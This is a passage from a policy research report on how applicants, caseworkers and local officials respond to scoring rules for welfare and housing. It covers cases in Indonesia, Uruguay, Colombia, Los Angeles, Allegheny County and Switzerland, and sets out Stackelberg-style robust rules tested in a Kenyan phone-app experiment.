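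If a planner must apply the same rule to both groups, it cannot correct for a known difference in how easily they can raise their scores. Suppose everyone with a need of 5 or more should get help, and people in one group can add two points to their scores while people in the other can add none. A cut-off of 5 lets in people from the first group with needs of 3 and 4. A cut-off of 7 keeps them out but excludes people from the second group with needs of 5 and 6. A cut-off of 6 lets in people from the first group with a need of 4 and excludes people from the second with a need of 5. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, found that even the planner's best rule makes errors in favour of the group that can raise its scores more easily.

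Hu and colleagues showed that helping the disadvantaged group compete can make both groups worse off. Suppose the planner had settled on a cut-off of 5, and a subsidy now lets the second group add two points at a reduced cost. The planner can then raise the cut-off to 7 and make no mistakes. But people in both groups with needs of 5 and 6, who used to qualify without doing anything, now have to pay to reach 7. People in the first group with needs of 3 and 4 lose their help, and no applicant gains. This doesn't happen with every subsidy, but it is a reason to judge subsidies by what happens to applicants as well as by the planner's error rate.

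### Televisions in Indonesia

The Indonesian census experiment by Banerjee and colleagues is good evidence that people's response to a scoring rule can be small even when they have an incentive to respond. In each of 34 provinces, the census asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and about either SIM cards or toilets.

Households in the television provinces were 15 percent less likely to report owning a flat-screen television in the follow-up survey, even though it was not used for targeting. This was a difference of 1.7 percentage points, since only about 11 percent of households had one. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported, and the difference in reported television ownership was gone a year later.

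Television sales would have had to fall by 61 percent for real ownership to have dropped that much in six months. Banerjee and colleagues ruled out a fall in sales of more than about 4 percent and attribute at least 96 percent of the change to reporting.

The pattern is consistent with households weighing how much a false answer would help them against how hard the item was to hide, even though the government kept its formula secret. Banerjee and colleagues estimated that, under a formula like the government's, denying ownership of a television would raise many owners' chances of qualifying by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.5 to 7 points for the other items. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet. Households seem to have guessed roughly right about which answer would have mattered most, although the government never used the added questions to select anyone.

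Every province in the experiment had a means test, and the provinces differed only in two questions on a long list. The results therefore show how people respond when a government adds one more asset to the list, not how they respond to the whole list. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that the full test would act like a 15 percent tax on consumption if households understood it completely. The experiment also did not measure false answers on the targeting census, where households had more to gain from them.

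### Coworkers in Uruguay

A study from Uruguay found a much larger response. The country's AFAM-PE programme pays a cash benefit to poor families and covered 44 percent of children in 2018. Every month, officials compare each household's registered income, mainly wages from formal jobs, with a threshold. A household that crosses the threshold can lose the whole benefit, which does not shrink gradually as income rises. In a survey, 61 percent of recipients knew of the programme's school or health conditions, but only 9 percent knew that it had other requirements, such as the income limit.

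In *Enforcement Spillovers and the Efficiency Costs of Means-Tested Transfers*, Vilá, Bergolo and Cruces (2026) studied what happened when a recipient's colleague lost the benefit. They compared the coworkers of people whose household income was just above the threshold with the coworkers of people just below it. Which side of the threshold someone fell on was close to chance, but being above it made them more than 50 percentage points more likely to have the benefit suspended. The sample included 8,568 coworkers who also received the benefit.

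Registered earnings were 20 percent lower among the coworkers of people just above the threshold. Not all of those people were suspended, so the estimated effect of an actual suspension is larger, about a third of earnings. The drop appeared within two months and lasted at least a year. Almost all of it came from people leaving formal employment, and survey evidence suggests most of them moved to informal jobs rather than stopping work.

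This response combines real change with concealment. The workers left formal jobs, which in Uruguay carry rights to health insurance, unemployment insurance and a pension. But their income fell by less than the government's records indicated, so a planner that relied on those records would overestimate how poor they were. Leaving helped some workers keep their benefit, since the affected coworkers became 9 percentage points less likely to be suspended themselves. Others may have left formal jobs that posed no threat to their benefit, because the study chose coworkers whose household income was well below the threshold.

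LISER, the Luxembourg research institute that published the paper, attributes the effect to conversations at work. The evidence is strong but indirect, since nobody recorded the conversations. The effect was concentrated in small firms and among similar coworkers, and it was nearly three times as large when the suspended person had contacted the programme's support service. Trouble at the firm is an unlikely explanation, because coworkers who did not receive the benefit showed no significant response.

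Vilá and colleagues estimate that each dollar of net public spending on the programme produces 53 cents of value if one counts only the households directly exposed to the income check, and 36 cents if one includes the coworkers. Explaining the rule may not help. Their IZA World of Labor article, *When benefit sanctions spread through the workplace*, says that clearer communication could prevent reactions based on misunderstanding, but could also prompt more people to keep their registered earnings below the threshold.

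### Applying as a response

Many eligible people don't apply for benefits, which they would have to do before they could misreport or change jobs to qualify. In the United States, only 42 percent of eligible elderly people were enrolled in the food benefit SNAP in 2012, compared with 83 percent of all eligible people. *Take-up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2018) reports an experiment with about 30,000 people in Pennsylvania who were aged 60 or over and probably eligible but not enrolled. One group received a letter saying they were probably eligible, with a number to call, and usually a reminder postcard. Another received a similar letter and an offer of help with the application by phone, and a control group received nothing.

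| Group | Enrolled within nine months | Average monthly benefit of those enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 6% | $146 |
| Letter | 11% | $115 |
| Letter and help | 18% | $101 |

SNAP pays more to people with fewer resources, so the falling averages mean that the outreach drew in people who were less poor. If the people who would have enrolled anyway had the same average benefit as the control group, the table implies that those drawn in by either letter received only about $78 a month on average. They were also less sick, and more likely to be white and to speak English as their main language. The agency rejected a similar share of applications in all three groups, so they were not less eligible.

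A planner that trained its model on enrolled people would find average need almost a third lower in the group offered help than in the control group, although nobody's circumstances had changed. In a rationed housing queue, an error in the score could also put people who enrolled because of the offer ahead of someone in greater need.

A simple comparison of gains and costs does not easily explain the low enrolment in the control group. For people who would receive the larger benefits, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo put the expected value of applying at about $3,200 over two years, after allowing for the chance of rejection, and the cost at about $75, for five hours of the applicant's time. If time were the only cost, a rational person would decline to apply only if they thought their chance of success was below 2 percent. Shame or distrust could also keep people away, but it would have to outweigh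 a net gain of about $3,100. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo think it more likely that people underestimate their chances, and that the neediest underestimate them most.

The experiment covered elderly people who already had Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, so the figures may not apply to other groups. But it gives some reason to worry about the five-applicant example, because free help offered equally to everyone brought in people who were less needy than those who had managed without it. Uptake of advice on how to score well could easily be uneven in the same way.

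### When to expect a large response

People respond to the gain they believe is available, which may differ greatly from the actual gain. In Indonesia, the formula was secret and had dozens of inputs, and the census took place every three or four years. A household therefore had little reason to think that selling its television would bring it a benefit, and it could give a false answer without giving anything up. In Uruguay, coworkers could see from a suspension that one number mattered, and officials checked that number every month. In the programme's early years, the average family's benefit was worth about two-thirds of the minimum wage. Around a fifth of the country's workers were already informal, so informal work was a realistic alternative. A planner with a simple rule, a sharp threshold and a large benefit should expect a response closer to Uruguay's.

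Checking documents makes misreporting harder but does not rule it out. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (2026) gives a housing example in which applicants can prove facts in their favour, such as a disability or military service. These documents do not prove that an applicant has no adverse tenancy record, so someone who has one can leave it out. If the city penalises adverse records heavily, it relies on the information that applicants have the most reason to withhold.

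By these standards, a housing survey like the VI-SPDAT is quite exposed to gaming. A home is worth far more than a food benefit, and changing an answer is easy unless somebody checks it. The response is limited because many applicants don't know which answers count. A complicated model with a secret formula may keep them from finding out for a while, and Banerjee and colleagues suspect that complexity partly explains why proxy means tests distort behaviour so little. But Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often learn about a rule from its decisions, as the coworkers in Uruguay did. An agency that finds little gaming in the first year of a new score should therefore keep checking, especially if the score determines who gets something valuable and applicants talk to one another.

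## How caseworkers and officials respond to a score

Most applicants have to guess how a scoring rule works, but the caseworkers and local officials who administer it often know, and may have seen the formula. They enter the answers for hundreds of cases, so one person's habits can change far more records than any household could. They also have their own aims, such as a mayor who may want votes or a caseworker who may want a home for a particular client.

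### Colombia's poverty index

In the early 1990s Colombia introduced a proxy means test based on a survey called the Census of the Poor, or SISBEN. Each family got a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, and urban families who scored 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the software that calculated the scores. Municipalities chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers themselves.

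Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, traced how local politicians' use of this system changed as they learned more about it. Their working paper (2010) gives the details, using records on about 18 million urban residents. At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify. Municipalities held far more interviews around mayoral elections, most noticeably before the 1997 election. This was opportunistic but not necessarily corrupt, since a poor family needed an interview to get any benefits.

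Some time after July 1997, the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just below the threshold of 47 than just above it, and this gap grew over time. The election-time surges in interviews disappeared.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most of them matched, so officials had seldom overwritten a final score and the false information was mostly in the answers. In one municipality, the records show interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All had a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data-entry person. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97 percent of them scored below 47. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would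 have passed nearly all these records, and an analyst who refitted the formula to them would have used data from invented households.

The 1999 recession would not explain a break in the scores at exactly 47, although it made many Colombians poorer. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to separate household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody had a reason to alter the answers, and found no break.

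The evidence that politicians were behind it comes from elections. The break was larger in municipalities where the previous mayoral race had been close, but only in the six months before an election. It was also slightly smaller in places where more people read newspapers or where there were many community organisations.

By a rough calculation, three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. Camacho and Conover leave open whether this was harmful overall, because some of those people may have been poor but misjudged by the formula. That is possible, but the 45,000 identical sets of answers were not corrections of individual families' errors. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government changed the questionnaire, kept the new formula secret and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities.

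### The same pattern with a different cause

Scores in Georgia also bunched just below a threshold, but households caused this by asking for new assessments. McConnell and Millán-Quijano also checked whether officials were involved. If interviewers had been helping families get below the 65,000 threshold, repeat interviews should have lowered scores more often for families just above it than for those just below. Repeat interviews lowered scores at about the same rate on both sides, and the agency penalised families for false information at about the same rate too.

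The families that requested reassessment because of the threshold were also poorer than others with similar scores. They were about 20 percent less likely to be in the top third by earned income, so at least some of the requests probably corrected real mistakes. An analyst who saw only the final scores could not have distinguished Georgia's case from Colombia's. Georgia's records of who requested each reassessment and why show the difference, and any agency that allows changes to a score would benefit from keeping similar records.

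### How a survey became the gate to housing

American cities used to allocate housing help mostly by lottery or first come, first served, according to *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless people get scarce housing* (Stern, 2024). In 2012 the federal housing department, HUD, began requiring local systems to assess everyone in a standard way and put the most vulnerable first. A year later, two consulting groups, OrgCode and Community Solutions, combined their questionnaires into the VI-SPDAT, which was quick to adopt and produced a single number. More than a quarter of the country's roughly 400 local systems reported using it, according to the *CESTTRR Final Report 2023* (2023), from a research project on the Los Angeles version.

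The questions are personal. A person gets a point for taking an ambulance four or more times in six months, and other points depend on drug use, debts or being beaten up. The Markup's *L.A.’s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* describes how staff called matchers filled vacancies in Los Angeles. They began with people who scored 17, 16 and 15, and worked down the list if those people did not meet a building's conditions, such as a minimum age.

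The score was poor at identifying the people it was meant to find. In *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024) cite a 2018 analysis in which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found from its own data that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homeless services. Dennis Culhane, a social policy researcher, told The Markup that the survey predicted death, jail or hospital stays about as well as a coin flip.

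It also gave lower scores to Black people. The Markup analysed more than 130,000 surveys from the Los Angeles area and found that, in 2021, 39 percent of White adults were in the highest-priority group, compared with 35 percent of Latino adults and 33 percent of Black adults. Among people under 25, the figures were 67, 56 and 46 percent.

A gap in scores could reflect a real gap in need, so it is more informative to compare scores with what later happened to people. Stern reports that Eric Rice's team at the University of Southern California did this using county records of deaths, jail stays, emergency visits and continued homelessness. Black clients were 6 percent more likely than white clients to have a score that understated their risk, and Latino clients were 3 percent more likely. These records are imperfect too, because jail stays depend partly on how the police treat people.

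Rice's team concluded that many clients were afraid to answer honestly because nobody had told them how the agency would use their answers. Los Angeles had instructed its staff "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS", on the grounds that people would feel alienated if staff referred to them as numbers. But a person who didn't know that admitting to drug use could help them get a home had good reason to deny it. Secrecy therefore seems to have led people to understate their need, whereas the usual worry about publishing a formula is that people will exaggerate.

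### Between the client and the score

The caseworkers knew how much the answers counted toward the score. In *Playing God*, Koumoundouros, Petry and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 staff who gave the survey in Los Angeles. The staff described deciding when and whom to assess, whether to tell clients their scores, and how to make a score match the vulnerability they saw.

Stern describes a man who had taken the survey at least twice and scored 6, below the county's cut-off of 8. In late 2021 Debra Gatlin, who worked for the county's mental health department, assured him that the questions were not meant to get him into trouble. He told her about his military service and other things he had kept from earlier interviewers, and he scored 16. He then had several homes to choose from. Most of the ten-point increase seems to have come from the conversation rather than any change in his condition.

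One matcher told The Markup about case managers who were notorious for giving every client a 17, because they knew that a high score meant housing. Suppose two caseworkers each have ten clients with the same range of needs, and the city has six homes. If both score honestly, each caseworker's three neediest clients get homes. If one gives every client a 17 and the other has no 17s, all six homes go to the first caseworker's clients, at least three of whom need them less than the people they displace. The second caseworker then has a reason to do the same. If both do, all 20 clients are tied and the score can't help choose among them.

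A housing organisation could also openly ask the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) for an exception to the score. One organisation gave The Markup the example of a terminally ill cancer patient who had not been homeless long enough to score highly. Such an exception houses the person without putting a false answer in the database.

### Allegheny County's switch to administrative data

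In August 2020 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which relies on records the county already holds rather than an interview. These include records on jail, courts, health care, child welfare and earlier homelessness. Three models, none of which uses race, each estimate a person's chance of one outcome in the next 12 months: a jail stay, a hospital stay for mental health or addiction, or four or more emergency-room visits. The tool combines the three results into a score from 1 to 10.

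Some people have few county records, perhaps because they have just moved to the county or have avoided services while fleeing domestic violence. Staff give these people a fallback survey, the Alt-AHA, made up of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same risks, and then use the higher of the two scores.

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single adults made between January 2018 and March 2022. One of the researchers led the development of the AHA, although the results are not especially favourable to it. "Enrolled" here means that a housing provider took the person on, which does not guarantee a home.

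| | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Average VI-SPDAT score, before the switch | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Average AHA score, after the switch | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Enrolled, before | 14.5% | 17.6% |
| Enrolled, after | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Took the fallback survey, after | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled, among those who took it | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The new score changed who got help. Before the switch, enrolment followed the VI-SPDAT score and had almost no relation to the AHA score, which the researchers calculated afterwards for those clients. After the switch, people with high AHA scores were much more likely to enrol. Black clients no longer scored lower on average, but the racial gap in enrolment remained.

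Much of the remaining gap came from the fallback survey. Among people whom staff assessed with the AHA alone, Black and white clients enrolled at similar rates. White clients were twice as likely to take the survey, mainly because the county had less data on them. Those who took it were about twice as likely to enrol as Black clients who did. Eligibility rules also contributed, since white clients were more often chronically homeless, which can give a person priority. Once Cheng and colleagues controlled for such differences, the gap among people who took the survey was no longer statistically significant. But there were only 399 such assessments, so it is hard to say how much of the gap the rules explain. The pandemic changed housing policy around the time of the switch, so the rise in enrolment for both groups may have little to do with the AHA.

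The rule that the higher score counts may also matter. Among people with both scores, the two were essentially uncorrelated. If two unrelated scores are each equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, one score averages 5.5 but the higher of the two averages 7.15. A second assessment would then add 1.65 points on average even if it measured nothing. The county's actual scores were not spread so evenly. The rule exists for a good reason, since people with few records often get AHA scores that are too low, but it favours whichever group gets the second assessment more often.

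### Whether administrative data removes gaming

With the AHA, a client cannot lower their score by hiding a hospital stay, and a caseworker cannot raise it by rephrasing a question. That kind of influence was the easiest to exert under the VI-SPDAT. Cheng and colleagues did not test for gaming, but the AHA's design still allows it in some obvious places.

Staff sometimes choose to use the fallback survey in cases that don't require it. The second score can only help the client, so a caseworker who disagrees with a low AHA score has a way to raise it. Staff must record their reasons, and one reason they gave was that the client had made little use of services. This may be a sensible correction, because someone who avoids hospitals can be very ill and still have few records. But it also brings back the interview, with the same problems of trust and prompting, for the people the county knows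 least about.

People could also try to influence the records themselves. If emergency visits raise a score, a person who goes to the emergency room looks needier than an equally sick person who stays away. Few people would go to hospital repeatedly to get a place on a waiting list, but an advocate might well encourage a reluctant client to go, or make sure that a service logs every contact. So administrative data probably reduces gaming and shifts some of the rest to places where an agency can see it, such as the recorded reasons for using the fallback survey, but the score then partly measures contact with public services.

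### What replaced the VI-SPDAT

OrgCode announced in 2020 that it would phase out the survey, but replacing it has been slow. Seattle and the surrounding county stopped using it to set priorities in October 2020, according to KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a presentation by the regional homelessness authority. Staff first used medical records to prioritise people at risk from COVID-19. Since April 2023 the main criterion has been how long people say they have been homeless, which the authority considers inequitable and a poor guide to other risks. It is also very easy to exaggerate once people know that it counts. In September 2025 a focus group was still comparing alternatives, according to KCRHA's *Coordinated Entry Updates* (2025). Some places have kept the survey. Santa Clara County's forms page, Bitfocus' *Spanish Forms & Manuals*, offers a version updated in June 2025.

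Los Angeles now uses a 19-question survey for adults, the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT). LA County HSH's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026), a notice for staff training in April, says that LA HAT replaces the VI-SPDAT. LA HAT appears to be the tool Stern described in December 2024, when LAHSA planned to introduce it the following month. Researchers had used five years of hospital, criminal and death records to find which survey questions were related to later harm. They dropped the unrelated questions, weighted the rest using linear regression, and adjusted the model so that its accuracy would not differ by race.

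LA HAT uses administrative data to choose the weights but still relies on a caseworker to collect the answers. The new weights should improve its predictions if people answer as they did in the old data. They don't stop a caseworker from coaxing or inflating answers, and a shorter survey may be easier to learn. Caseworkers also still help decide who gets which home, because officials held back an algorithm for matching people to housing. There seems to be no published evaluation of LA HAT in use.

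Responsibility for the system is changing too. In October 2026 the region's homelessness body chose the county to take over data management from LAHSA (*LA Region Homeless Entity Awards LA County as Data Lead*, 2026). In November a federal judge approved a gradual transfer of federal homelessness money from LAHSA to the county (Gerda, *Judge makes it official*, 2026).

### When to spend an override

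A caseworker who can depart from a score usually cannot do so every time, because places run out and supervisors notice. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this limit as a fixed number of overrides that the caseworker can use over a fixed number of periods. In each period, there is one place for two households. The default rule gives it to the worse-off household, and an override gives it to the other one if that household would benefit more.

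The best strategy is to override only when the gain is at least as large as the expected gain from saving the override for later. Suppose a caseworker has two decisions left and one override. Half the time, the default is the best choice and an override would gain nothing. The rest of the time, an override gains 10 on average. Saving the override for the last decision therefore gains 5 on average, so the caseworker should use it now only for a gain of 5 or more.

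How often a caseworker should override in the first period depends on how the gains vary. If every useful override gains exactly 10, the caseworker should override at the first opportunity, which comes in the first period half the time. If nine out of ten useful overrides gain 1 and the tenth gains 91, the average is still 10 and the threshold is still 5, but the caseworker should override in the first period only 5 percent of the time. Multiplying every gain by a hundred would change neither answer, because the threshold would rise by the same factor. Pokharel and colleagues proved this for a broad class of distributions. A low rate of overrides therefore doesn't show that caseworkers think little is at stake, since they may be saving their overrides for a rare emergency.

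Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records from 2008 to 2014 from homeless services in St. Louis, where caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. These caseworkers had no scoring formula to override, so the researchers fitted a simple decision tree to the placements and counted each placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. Some of these must be ordinary decisions that the tree was too simple to capture, although the main results held for trees of different sizes.

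Caseworkers were less likely to override the tree's prediction and send a household to a shelter when places had recently opened in transitional housing. The odds were 19 percent lower when about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week. Overrides were also more common on Mondays and in October, when the federal budget year begins. That would fit caseworkers who use a limited number of overrides early, but these caseworkers had not been given a fixed number, and weekend staffing could also explain the Monday pattern.

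The link to vacancies is the firmer result, and it matters for a planner trained on caseworkers' decisions. Two identical families may get different placements because a room came free one week and not another. Unless the records include vacancies, the planner will treat some of these chance differences as judgements about need.

### Caseworkers who see a prediction

A prediction can change how caseworkers behave even when they are free to ignore it. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports an experiment at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg. An algorithm predicted how long each newly registered job seeker would be unemployed, so that caseworkers could give early support to people likely to be out of work for a long time. The main sample, from October 2013 to February 2014, had 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Each caseworker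 saw the prediction for a randomly chosen half of their cases.

The caseworkers did the opposite of what the programme's designers intended. They were more likely to hold a second meeting within a month with people the algorithm predicted would find work within 90 days, but not with people it predicted would take a long time. The first group also found jobs faster than similar people whose predictions the caseworkers had not seen, with no sign of lower pay afterwards. The extra meetings seem to have helped, but they went to people who already had good prospects.

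The algorithm does not seem to have convinced caseworkers. About three months later, their own estimates had changed only a little more in cases where they had seen a prediction than in cases where they had not. They also did not simply prefer easy cases, since without a prediction they did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly.

Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. If a supervisor can see that the algorithm predicted 80 days, a job seeker who is still unemployed after 120 makes the caseworker look bad. A caseworker who expects the person to take 100 days has to cut that by a fifth to meet the prediction, which extra meetings might achieve. One who expects 300 days would have to cut it by almost three-quarters and may not try. If the algorithm predicts 200 days, the caseworker who expects 100 already expects to beat the prediction.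 The explanation fits the finding that meetings increased most when both the algorithm and the caseworker expected a short spell. But the experiment did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so the explanation remains untested.

The algorithm was also very inaccurate. It explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3 percent. It relied partly on caseworkers' answers about each person's motivation and self-confidence, and at first most caseworkers refused to fill in the questionnaire. A more accurate algorithm might have earned more trust, but it would not have removed the fear of missing a target.

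### How much discretion to allow

The case for discretion is that caseworkers know things the score leaves out. Examples include the cancer patient in Los Angeles and the client in Allegheny County whose file contains little because they avoid services. Community Solutions, which helped create the VI-SPDAT, warned in 2016 that the survey did not remove the need for human judgement. The Swiss figures offer some support, since the caseworkers predicted better than the algorithm, although neither predicted well.

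The argument against discretion is that it makes a person's chances depend on who is helping them. Some case managers in Los Angeles gave the survey in their first week, without training, while others gave every client a score of 17. In Colombia, the benefits of local control went partly to people whose votes a mayor needed. The Swiss caseworkers had no such motive, but their discretion still sent help away from the group the programme was for.

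The case for letting caseworkers request exceptions to a score is much stronger than the case for letting them change the answers behind it. A request leaves the score as it was, and the agency can count the exceptions, review the reasons and see which clients benefit. A caseworker who inflates the answers may get the same home for the same client, but the false answers stay in the data and affect the weights used to score later applicants. Colombia's officials had no legitimate way to depart from the score, and they changed the answers on a huge scale. Allowing exceptions would not have stopped a mayor who was buying votes, but it might satisfy a caseworker who thinks the score is wrong about one client, if the agency decides quickly and grants enough requests to make asking worthwhile.

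## Decision rules that anticipate the response

A planner that expects people to respond to its rule has four main options. It can keep the rule secret, drop the features that people can most easily change, retrain the model as the data shift, or commit to a rule that already allows for the response. Economists model the last option as a Stackelberg game, in which the planner fixes its rule first and people then respond to it. This option is the most demanding because someone has to estimate the response before deploying the rule.

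### Secrecy, fewer features and retraining

A secret rule works until someone figures it out. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a news report about an African lender that used phone records to decide who could borrow. A fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study its approvals for several months, worked out the pattern and took $30,000 in a day. Few applicants for aid could do this, but a local official who has the formula can use it on thousands of records, as happened in Colombia. Secrecy can also do harm while it lasts, as in Los Angeles, where it led some people to hide facts that would have raised their scores.

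An agency that drops easily changed features treats every feature as either fixed or worthless, but most are somewhere in between. Owning a television is a sign of wealth even if some families lie about it, so a formula that leaves it out loses that information.

Retraining uses whatever information remains after people respond, but it may never settle on a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three features, with numbers chosen to make gaming matter a lot. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting it to the new data cut the error to about 1,500, but the next refit raised it to 4,200 again, and the model was still oscillating after a thousand rounds. A rule that anticipated the response had an error of 6.9.

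That comparison is a little unfair to retraining, because the staff in the simulation kept only the latest round of data. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the simulation with each model fitted to all the data so far, much as the benefit office did when it refitted to its full records. The swings died out and the error settled at 7.2, only slightly worse than with commitment. An agency that has to retrain would therefore benefit from keeping its old records.

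### Fitting the rule to the response

Björkegren and colleagues derive the committed rule for a planner that pays aid according to a linear formula, α + βx, where x is a recorded feature, β is its weight and α is a constant. Suppose raising the feature by an amount d costs a person ½cd², so each further increase is harder than the last. Raising the feature slightly more brings β in extra aid per unit and costs cd per unit, so the person stops where the two are equal, at d = β/c. The planner then records x + β/c instead of x.

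With several features, β becomes a list of weights and c becomes a matrix, C, which also shows whether changing one feature makes another easier to change. The recorded features are then x + C⁻¹β. People differ in how easily they can change their features, so each person has their own C.

An ordinary regression picks the α and β that minimise the average of (y − α − βx)², where y is the aid the person ought to get. The committed planner includes the response in the formula and minimises the average of (y − α − β(x + C⁻¹β))². β now appears twice because it is used to predict y from x and also gives people an incentive to change x. The planner needs at least an estimate of how costs vary across the population, but does not need to know which applicant has which costs.

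The formula assumes aid rises smoothly with the feature, which gives everyone the same incentive to change it. The formula does not apply directly to a programme like Georgia's, where payments fall in steps.

### A worked example

Suppose true need has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and a survey score equals need when nobody has a reason to change it. Half the population cannot change their scores. The other half have a cost c of 1/2, so they raise their scores by 2β. The average score rises by β, and staff reset α so that average aid still matches average need.

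The average squared error is then (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term arises because a weight below 1 gives too little extra aid to people with greater need. The second arises because people who can shift their scores get β² too much and everyone else gets β² too little.

| Strategy | Weight β | Error | Extra aid for people who can shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret rule that nobody works out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
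| The same rule once people work it out | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Drop the score | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Retrain until the model settles | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.93 |
| Commit | 0.59 | 0.289 | 0.70 |

The ordinary regression gives β = 1, which is perfect until people respond. The error is then 2, which is worse than ignoring the score and giving everyone the same amount. Even after staff reset α, the regression does no better than giving everyone the same amount.

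When staff retrain, the best weight on the current data is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the weight that produced those data. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.68. This is the performatively stable model. The committed planner minimises the whole error formula and gets 0.59, which is performatively optimal. It chooses a lower weight because that gives people less reason to shift.

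Commitment lowers the error by 9 percent compared with retraining, but the planner has to keep a weight that doesn't best fit its own data. An analyst studying the data produced under a weight of 0.59 would find that 0.74 fits better, with an error of 0.258 instead of 0.289. If the agency adopted 0.74, people would respond and the error would rise to 0.370. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* makes the same general point, that the best committed rule is flatter than the one that retraining settles on. It lists government targeting among the cases where a planner can commit. Competing lenders may not be able to, since each would want to use the weight that best fits the borrowers it sees. A welfare agency has no competitors, but its analysts will still propose a better-fitting weight every year.

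The damage comes from people's unequal ability to shift. If everyone shifted by the same amount, resetting α would cancel the shift. A lower weight also leaves some honest applicants worse off. Someone with a need of 2 who cannot shift gets 1.0 under the ordinary rule, 0.90 under the stable rule and 0.83 under the committed rule.

### Measuring the costs in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested the method on people in Nairobi. They built a smartphone app similar to those of Kenya's digital lenders and recruited 1,557 people to install it. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as how many texts people sent and how often they charged the battery.

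In some weeks participants got a flat payment whatever they did, which showed their natural behaviour. In others, the researchers offered each person a reward for one behaviour, choosing both the behaviour and the amount at random. For example, one person might get 12 shillings, or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call. A few people lost money for each action instead. Because the rewards were assigned at random, the researchers could attribute average differences in behaviour to them and work out how hard each behaviour was to change.

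| Behaviour in a week | Estimated cost c | Predicted increase for 1 cent per action |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is 1/c, from the formula for d. Texts were easy to change, calls were harder, and behaviour that depended on many other people was harder still, as were complicated measures such as how much a person's texting varied from day to day. Some of these estimates are rough. When the researchers compared behaviour directly, an extra cent per text raised the number sent by about 25, but with a standard error of 16.

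Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. People who rated their own technical skills as advanced found it only 9 percent easier than others, so most of this variation came from things the researchers could not observe.

### What disclosure cost

In the last stage, from late 2019 to January 2020, participants got messages offering them rewards if the app guessed that they had a certain trait. One offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, for seeming to have a high income. Others offered rewards for seeming intelligent or married, among other things. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a standard rule or one that anticipated how people would respond. They also randomly decided whether to show the formula and a calculator that let people see how each behaviour would change their payment.

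The standard rule for income paid 0.63 cents for each call made and 0.07 cents for each text received, and deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents. It replaced texts received with a deduction for evening texts, which were harder to change.

The table gives the typical error in dollars across all the characteristics, calculated as the square root of the average squared difference between the payment under the rule and the correct payment.

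| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted from ordinary weeks, with no response | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Formula disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 percent and the robust rule's by 11 percent. With both rules public, the robust rule's error was 11 percent lower than the standard rule's, a statistically significant difference. For income alone, the difference was 5 percent and could easily have been chance. The disclosed robust rule's error was 9.3 percent higher than the hidden standard rule's, which is the relevant comparison for an agency that wants to replace a secret formula with an open one.

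Hiding the formula protected it for a week. When participants knew only what the app was trying to guess, 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when people saw the formula. But the experiment's design also prevented people from learning, since nobody who had seen a formula for income later faced a hidden one for income.

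The advantage of the robust rule is better established than the 23 percent figure. The 2026 appendix also gives results for people who had never received a reward for the behaviours in the rule they faced. Among them, the standard rule had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, so disclosure did no measurable harm, though the hidden figure is imprecise (standard error $0.45). The robust rule still did better than the standard one when both were disclosed, with an error of $4.11.

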